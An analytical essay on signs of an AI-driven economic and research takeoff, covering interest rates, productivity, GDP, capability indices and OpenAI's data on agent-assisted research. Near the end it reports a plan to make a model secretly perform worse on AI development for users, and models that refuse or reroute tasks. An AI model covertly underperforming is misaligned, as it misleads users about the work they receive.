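Interest rates could give the earliest warning, because they depend on what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set out the argument formally in 2025. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, since an extra dollar will mean less to them later than it does now. They will lend only at a high real rate, meaning the rate after inflation. The standard formula is

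r = ρ + θ × g,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With an impatience of 1 percent and a θ of 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of about 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent gives about 31.

Savers cannot be sure of a boom, so consider a chance of one. Suppose they expect growth of 2 percent for the next five years. After that, either it stays at 2 percent or it jumps to 30 percent for another five. The ten-year real rate then depends on how likely they think the jump is:

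| Chance of the boom | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 25% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 7.6% |
| 100% | 16.3% |

Even a 10 percent chance of a boom adds about three quarters of a percentage point to interest rates, which bond traders would notice. If savers saw a 50 percent chance of a boom, rates would be far higher than the tracker's neutral or mild range suggests.

Investment can also raise interest rates. If new machines become very profitable, firms compete to borrow money for them, and rates rise even if savers do not expect a takeoff.

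The mild reading for interest rates is in one way more interesting than the two strong ones, because real rates had been falling for most of the two decades before 2019 and had to reverse direction to score at all. But there are plenty of other reasons for high rates in 2026. Mutikani reports in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* that the Federal Reserve was holding its main rate at 3.75 to 4 percent amid elevated inflation and a war with Iran, and that economists expected an increase in December. Borrowing to build data centres also pushes rates up, even if the data centres turn out not to be worth building.

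The argument also assumes that savers expect to share in the boom. A worker who expects AI to enrich shareholders and take her job has good reason to save more, which lowers rates. A widespread fear that AI will kill everyone would raise rates, because people would have less reason to save. A high rate could therefore reflect either that fear or the expectation of a boom.

Savers may also be wrong. Experienced forecasters gave a 10 percent chance to a mathematical breakthrough that arrived within months, and there is no obvious reason to think bondholders understand AI better. Low real rates are therefore good evidence that savers do not expect explosive growth within ten years, but much weaker evidence that such growth will not happen.

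### Productivity is good but not unusual

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, with output growing by 3.7 percent and hours by 0.1 percent. A takeoff might well begin with output growing much faster than hours, but single quarters are very noisy. Over the whole year, productivity rose by 2.1 percent.

CME Group puts productivity growth at 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.0 percent in 2024 and 2.2 percent in 2025, so growth slowed in 2025 to just above its 2023 rate. The Tribune reports average growth of 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. That is a real improvement, but the later period starts three years before ChatGPT's release.

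Productivity growth rates are small enough that revisions matter. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked from mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged. Together with a good fourth quarter, this raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. Statisticians published the latest productivity figures before they raised their estimate of third-quarter output, so the 3.6 percent figure will probably be revised up.

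Productivity can rise without better technology. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points to tighter immigration policy, which has removed many workers from less productive sectors such as farming and construction. For example, if 90 workers each produce $100 an hour and 10 each produce $50, average productivity rises by 2.5 percent when five of the less productive workers leave, even though no one produces more.

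A rough calculation shows how much AI might have added to productivity. The Nightly cites an estimate that 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31 percent a year earlier. If they used it for a tenth of their hours and got 30 percent more done in those hours, total output per hour would be 1.2 percent higher than without AI. The increase in users over that year would account for 0.3 points of that, far too little to see in noisy productivity data. The tenth and the 30 percent are guesses, and agents that work alone for hours could make both much larger.

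The same arithmetic casts doubt on bigger claims. Fortune (2026) cites a London School of Economics study suggesting that people in certain professions who use AI may save a whole workday a week. Someone who does five days' work in four produces 25 percent more per hour. If all of the 41 percent of workers who use AI did this and used the spare day productively, output per hour would be about 10 percent higher. Productivity rose by 7.4 percent over the three years to 2025, and growth at the old annual rate of 1.5 percent would have accounted for 4.6 percent, leaving less than 3 percent for AI and everything else combined. Either few people save a day a week, or many do but spend it on something that the statistics do not count.

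### Better tools or more of them

Labour productivity also rises when firms give each worker more equipment, which economists call capital deepening. Leaving aside changes in workers' skills,

labour productivity growth = total factor productivity growth + capital's share × growth of capital per hour.

If capital earns 40 percent of income and capital per hour worked grows by 3 percent, capital deepening adds 1.2 percentage points to labour productivity growth. If labour productivity rose by 2.1 percent, only 0.9 points would then reflect greater efficiency. Separating the two matters now because companies are buying computers at an extraordinary rate, which can raise labour productivity before anyone has learned to use them well.

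The San Francisco Fed's quarterly series *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) corrects for how hard people and machines are working. Poleg averages it over five years and finds no sustained acceleration in the AI era up to mid-2026. However, a five-year average is slow to show a change. If growth jumped by two percentage points in the latest year, the average would rise by only 0.4 points.

The technology boom of the 1990s is a more hopeful precedent. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* compares recent years with that boom, when labour productivity and total factor productivity also diverged before the full benefits became clear. Its outlook is "cautious optimism". A repeat of the 1990s would still be an ordinary productivity boom, and that one ended within a decade. The J-curve is another reason to expect measured gains to arrive late.

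### Building data centres is not the same as using them

One quarter of fast growth proves little about an AI-driven acceleration, because quarterly growth varies widely. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That was the fastest pace in three years, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher*. But a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows quarterly growth rising from 0.1 percent in early 2025 to 4 percent, then falling to 0.2 percent at the end of that year.

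Much of the new growth comes from building AI rather than anything AI has produced. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate, spending on computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and spending on software at 9.6 percent. A server counts as investment when a company buys it, even if it then sits idle.

Importing AI equipment does not in itself reduce output, because statisticians subtract imports only to cancel equipment already counted as investment. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on foreign chips. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $60 million, and output rises by the remaining $40 million. Analysts quoted in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* estimate that imports of AI equipment took about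 1.5 points off third-quarter growth. Kommersant wrongly concludes that AI investment is holding the economy back, but output would have been no higher without the purchases.

For the same reason, final sales to private domestic purchasers now overstate what Americans produce. Many analysts use this measure, which leaves out trade, government and changes in inventories, to judge the underlying strength of the economy. It grew at 5.8 percent, but it includes the full price of every imported chip.

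Investment adds to growth only while it is increasing. If spending on data centres rises from $400 billion to $600 billion in a $30 trillion economy, it adds up to 0.7 points to that year's growth. If it stays at $600 billion the next year, it adds nothing. A construction boom can therefore be mistaken for an AI-driven acceleration while spending rises, and for a slump when spending levels off, even if AI's capabilities haven't changed.

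Some of the effect is harder to separate. Consumer spending grew at 4.2 percent, mostly because of richer households whose shares had gained value before a recent sell-off in AI stocks. A family that renovates its kitchen because its AI shares have doubled adds to output, but its spending reflects expectations about AI. Electricity use has the same weakness as an indicator, because a data centre uses power whether or not its results are valuable.

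### Readings that would settle it

A convincing sign of a takeoff would be labour productivity growth averaging at least 5 percent over three consecutive calendar years, about three points above the recent rate. Two to three years are enough to confirm a rise that large, according to the earlier estimate of how noisy the series is. None of the three years should be a rebound from a recession. At least half of the increase should come from total factor productivity, and the increase should appear both in industries that supply AI and in those that buy it, such as insurance, retail and law.

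Evidence against a takeoff would take slightly longer to gather. If productivity growth averaged less than 3 percent from 2027 to 2030, that would be strong evidence against the claim that an economy-wide takeoff had begun by 2027, because a four-year average that low would occur only about 1 percent of the time if the true average had risen to 5 percent. It would still be consistent with slower forms of automation. In an earlier draft, Jones and Tonetti projected output just 4 percent above its old path by 2040, which adds less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth.

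The other series can support such a finding but not replace it. If workers' share of output fell two points a year for three years, from 53 to about 47 percent, the fall would be much too steep for the old trend to explain. If the ten-year real interest rate stayed three points above its mid-2026 level for a full year, and war, inflation policy and government borrowing could not explain it, that would show that savers or investors expected something extraordinary.

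The most useful evidence may come when spending on data centres stops growing, as it must at some point. Construction will then no longer add to output growth, and the machines already installed will have to produce enough to justify their cost. If productivity growth holds at 4 or 5 percent for two years after that, AI is probably the cause, whereas a fall back to 1.5 percent would mean that the 2026 boom came mostly from construction.

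## Whether AI research itself is speeding up

If a takeoff began with AI improving AI, the earliest signs should appear in AI development, well before they appear in economic statistics. Models would improve faster, and the people who build them would get more done.

### Four measures of ability

The most careful test so far is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It covers four measures:

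- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many tests of AI models into one scale
- METR's task lengths, which measure how long a software task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need
- a combined index of mathematics tests
- an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems

The mathematics index uses a formula from educational testing. The chance that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is

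1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Adding a fixed amount to θ multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor. A straight line on such an index therefore already means exponential growth in those odds, and an acceleration is something faster still.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so the researchers judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. For the Capabilities Index, they fitted each curve to the scores of AI models released up to June 2024, predicted scores for the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process.

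Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, a pair of straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. But several steadily accelerating curves also predicted well, so the results don't establish the shape of the growth.

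On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Models get only five attempts there and no outside tools, and companies have not trained them for such conditions. Only about a year of the data predates reasoning models, which also makes a break hard to detect. Progress has still been fast. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates that the length of task a model can manage doubled every 4.8 months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

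The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks, which a computer can grade. Epoch AI warns that harder-to-grade abilities may not have accelerated as much.

### A new method or a feedback loop

A better training method can speed up progress without any feedback. Models improve faster while companies exploit the method, and then the pace holds steady or drops back, whereas feedback would keep raising it. The table shows the points an index would gain each year in three invented cases that start out the same.

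| Case | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method that keeps paying off | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 56 |
| New method that runs out after two years | 14 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 40 |
| Feedback that raises the pace by 25% a year | 14 | 17.5 | 21.9 | 27.3 | 80.7 |

After two years, the feedback case is only 3.5 points ahead. A single model's score is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so telling the cases apart would take a third year.

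People found the method that made models improve faster in 2024 without much help from AI coding tools, and the timing is better evidence of this than the curves are. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in its index to April 2024, and a 40 percent acceleration in METR's series to October. Matheus Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, points out that this was at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers at AI companies much help. His date for when the tools became useful is based on anecdotes, but it would have to be wrong by more than a year for the tools to have caused the acceleration.

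Popst also suspects that the gain is temporary, because companies were scaling up expensive methods from a very low base. Suppose reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts that a computer scores, took up 1 percent of a training run's computing. A company could do ten times as much of it and use only 9 percent more computing in total. The next tenfold increase would raise the total by 83 percent, and the one after that would multiply it by 5.5. If the pace since 2024 depended on such increases, it should have slowed once they became expensive.

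### The index in 2026

There was no sign of a slowdown by late 2026. Using data up to September, Epoch AI found that the index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the earlier kind of model. In November, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. The trend predicted 168 for that week, with a 90 percent range of about 164.5 to 174, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the range. If the trend had not changed, a score that high would be expected about one time in twenty.

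The series was erratic in the months before. From June 9 to the end of August, no new model beat the record of 162.5, while the trend line rose to 165, which looked like a mild slowdown at the time. From June to November as a whole, the record rose at a rate of about 27 points a year, nearly twice the trend, but that figure overstates the pace because the period ends on a record high.

The score also didn't surprise forecasters. In April, traders on Manifold's play-money market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* thought a score between 170 and 175 was most likely, and their median forecast for the year was about 174. Extending the straight line would have given 170, so they already expected either some acceleration or a model that happened to score high.

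The high score could have causes other than AI doing research. Anthropic had been behind OpenAI on this index, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* suggests that its faster climb may partly reflect catching up. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released about a week after Fable 5.2, scored about the same. Anthropic is also buying more computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, and that Anthropic's reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If computing that triples every year accounts for half of the 14 points, fourfold growth would add nearly two more points a year.

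The index should distinguish these possibilities by the end of 2027. It would reach about 184 if the old trend continued, about 190 after a single jump of six points followed by growth at the old pace, and about 206 if the pace doubled and stayed there.

### Why task lengths are losing their value

METR's original series, published in March 2025, showed the length of tasks AI models can complete doubling about every seven months from 2019, or growing 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026, METR released a revised version with more long tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell to 4.3 months, or nearly sevenfold growth a year.

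Even people close to the data underestimated the pace. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that Claude Opus 4.5, the best measured model at the start of 2026, succeeded half the time on tasks of about five hours. The long-run trend implied that this length would rise to somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but within a couple of months the researcher thought forecasts based on the trend were much too cautious.

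The series has well-known weaknesses, several of which METR acknowledges. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the rest would take. The margins of error are very wide, and the trend changes somewhat with the mix of tasks. The tasks are all in software and related work. A 50 percent success rate is also too low for many real jobs, especially where checking the work takes hours.

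A more basic problem is that the tasks have become too easy. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, January's five hours would become almost 30 by December. To measure that well, METR would need many tasks longer than 30 hours. Timing three experts on each of 20 tasks that take 100 hours would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. The best-known measure of AI progress is therefore becoming less precise when it would be most useful for detecting a takeoff.

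### From written code to faster progress

People often confuse three quantities when they discuss AI research: the share of code that AI writes, how much faster an individual researcher works, and how much faster AI improves overall. Amodei's forecast of 90 percent was only about the share of code. That share can reach 100 percent while overall progress barely changes.

| Quantity | Assumption | Result |
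|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | AI writes all of it | 100% |
| Speed of each researcher | Coding took a quarter of the working week, and checking AI's code takes a fifth as long as writing it did | 1.25 times |
| Speed of software research | Researchers' work and computing power count equally | 1.12 times |
| Speed of overall AI progress | Half of progress comes from software and half from more computing | 1.06 times |

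The 1.12 is the square root of 1.25, because the researchers' contribution has a weight of one half and computing power has not changed. The last step averages 1.12 with 1, which gives software and computing equal weight. Epoch AI's figures suggest a roughly even split. It estimates that better software cuts the computing needed for a given ability about sixfold each year, while spending on computing grows three- to fourfold. In this example, the Capabilities Index would rise by 14.8 points a year instead of 14, a difference too small to notice.

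If computing keeps growing at its usual rate, software research would have to go three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress, and researchers would have to become nine times as productive. AI would then have to do at least eight ninths of their work, including most of the planning and judging of results.

### What OpenAI reports about its own research

OpenAI has published more data on this than any other company. By August, each active contributor was shipping several times as much code as before 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work Hours Everyday Than Human Researchers*. OpenAI cautioned, however, that more lines of code need not mean more research progress.

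Use of agents has grown quickly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that in mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents spent more than $600 a day on them at list prices. By October, the median was $2,400 a day and the top tenth of researchers spent at least $23,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day.

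Success rates are more informative than these inputs, because agents can work for hours without producing anything useful. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for work that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of assignments to monitor a training run, but at only 35 percent of those to launch one and 25 percent of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed which tasks they give to agents.

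Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand. At a success rate of 23 percent, the task then takes 2.8 hours on average. At 46 percent it takes 2.1 hours, and at 79 percent 1.1. The speedup therefore grows fastest as agents become reliable, and researchers gain little in the kinds of work where agents still fail three times out of four.

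OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what their team would give up to keep its best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40 percent of its people or 30 percent of its computing power. Taken together, the answers imply a rough speed-up. Let m be the factor by which agents raise a team's output, and w the weight of people's work in that output, with 1 − w for computing. If the team would be equally well off either way, then

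m × 0.6^w = 1 and m × 0.7^(1−w) = 1,

which gives a w of about 0.41 and an m of about 1.23. In other words, OpenAI's researchers behave as if computing matters somewhat more than people, and as if agents make their research about 23 percent more productive. That would speed up overall progress by about 12 percent, or from 14 index points a year to a little under 16.

OpenAI's own version of the index has in fact risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The match is weak evidence, because OpenAI's models score higher on its version than on Epoch AI's, the two series cover different periods, and the survey asked about a hypothetical trade. Researchers can also misjudge their own speed, as METR's first trial showed, though METR thinks newer models speed developers up materially.

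The available evidence suggests a modest gain. It is also compatible with no measurable speed-up of AI progress, and it does not support the idea that AI had already doubled the pace of progress.

The most interesting change is that some OpenAI researchers now credit AI with contributing to their ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the company's pre-training researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, they described working out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that one credited Codex with key insights and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working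 on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

A few remarks about two models are weak evidence, but research taste seemed the part of the work most likely to limit a feedback loop. Staff still complained that agents lacked it and produced sloppy work that needed close review. One said they had no confidence that people would stay ahead of agents for long.

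### The speeds that companies call dangerous

Some AI companies have written down how fast AI research would have to go before they considered it a serious danger. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can do AI research entirely by itself, or if a generation of improvement takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024 and this pace lasts several months.

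The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set the upper threshold for AI research at twice the average rate of progress from 2018 to early 2024.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "High", the lower of the company's two levels. It is the first model OpenAI has released with that rating, which is based on tests such as finding the cause of failed experiments and training a small language model in less time. thezvi doubts that these tests give a full picture by themselves, but finds them adequate alongside experience from internal use. In an OpenAI survey that closely followed the policy's wording, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer together with a model from 2024.

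The higher thresholds are much further off than they may seem. In the example above, researchers had to become nine times as productive to double overall progress. For a fivefold speed-up, they would have to become 81 times as productive, unless companies also got more computing power than usual. If computing limits research as tightly as the stricter estimates suggest, no number of AI researchers would be enough.

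Another weakness of a threshold based on speed alone is that people can cross it without help from AI. On Epoch AI's index, reasoning models already improve more than twice as fast as their predecessors did. This does not show that anyone has crossed Anthropic's threshold, which uses a different measure and an earlier baseline. But anyone applying such a threshold has to establish why progress sped up as well as by how much.

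### What outsiders can still see

All the public indices measure only models that companies allow others to test. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that outsiders could not test Claude Mythos 5 independently because Anthropic did not release it to the public.

A longer delay before release could hide an acceleration completely. Suppose progress inside a company speeds up from 14 to 21 points a year, while the delay between finishing a model and releasing it grows from three months to six. At the start of the year, the public model is 3.5 points behind the company's best. A year later, the public model is the one the company had after six months, which is 10.5 points above the company's best at the start. The public score has therefore risen by 14 points, the same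 as in a year before the acceleration.

Restrictions on released models add to the problem. Claude Fable 5 refuses some requests or passes them to an older model. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to the older model on roughly 8 percent of its tasks. If Fable 5 could solve 80 percent of the tasks and the older model 70 percent, the switch would lower the score by less than one percentage point, but counting refusals as failures would lower it by more than six. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists scores of 84 to 93 percent for Mythos 5 on a programming test whose tasks Fable 5's filters block.

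Anthropic has also limited what its public models will do for rival AI developers. It planned to make Fable 5 perform worse on AI development without telling the user, then dropped the secrecy after criticism, according to *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*. The software engineer Addy Osmani complained that users could still get more cautious treatment without knowing it because Anthropic doesn't publish how the restriction works, though he accepts that publishing this could help attackers. Trials with outside programmers may therefore understate how much AI helps the people who build it.

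Outsiders could still see some signs by comparing a company's progress with its staff and computing power, and by watching for sudden jumps. A company that released a model after holding it back for a year would gain 15 or 20 points at once instead of the usual few.

If AI research is speeding up, models should also get cheaper faster. Better software lets a company match last year's models with less computing, and competition gives it good reason to sell the result. At the current sixfold gain a year, a model that needed $100 million of computing to train would need about $17 million a year later. If software research went three times as fast, the yearly gain would be 6 × 6 × 6, or 216-fold, and the same model would need less than half a million dollars. Small companies and universities could then train models that only the largest companies could afford a year earlier, provided the new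 methods leaked or somebody published them.
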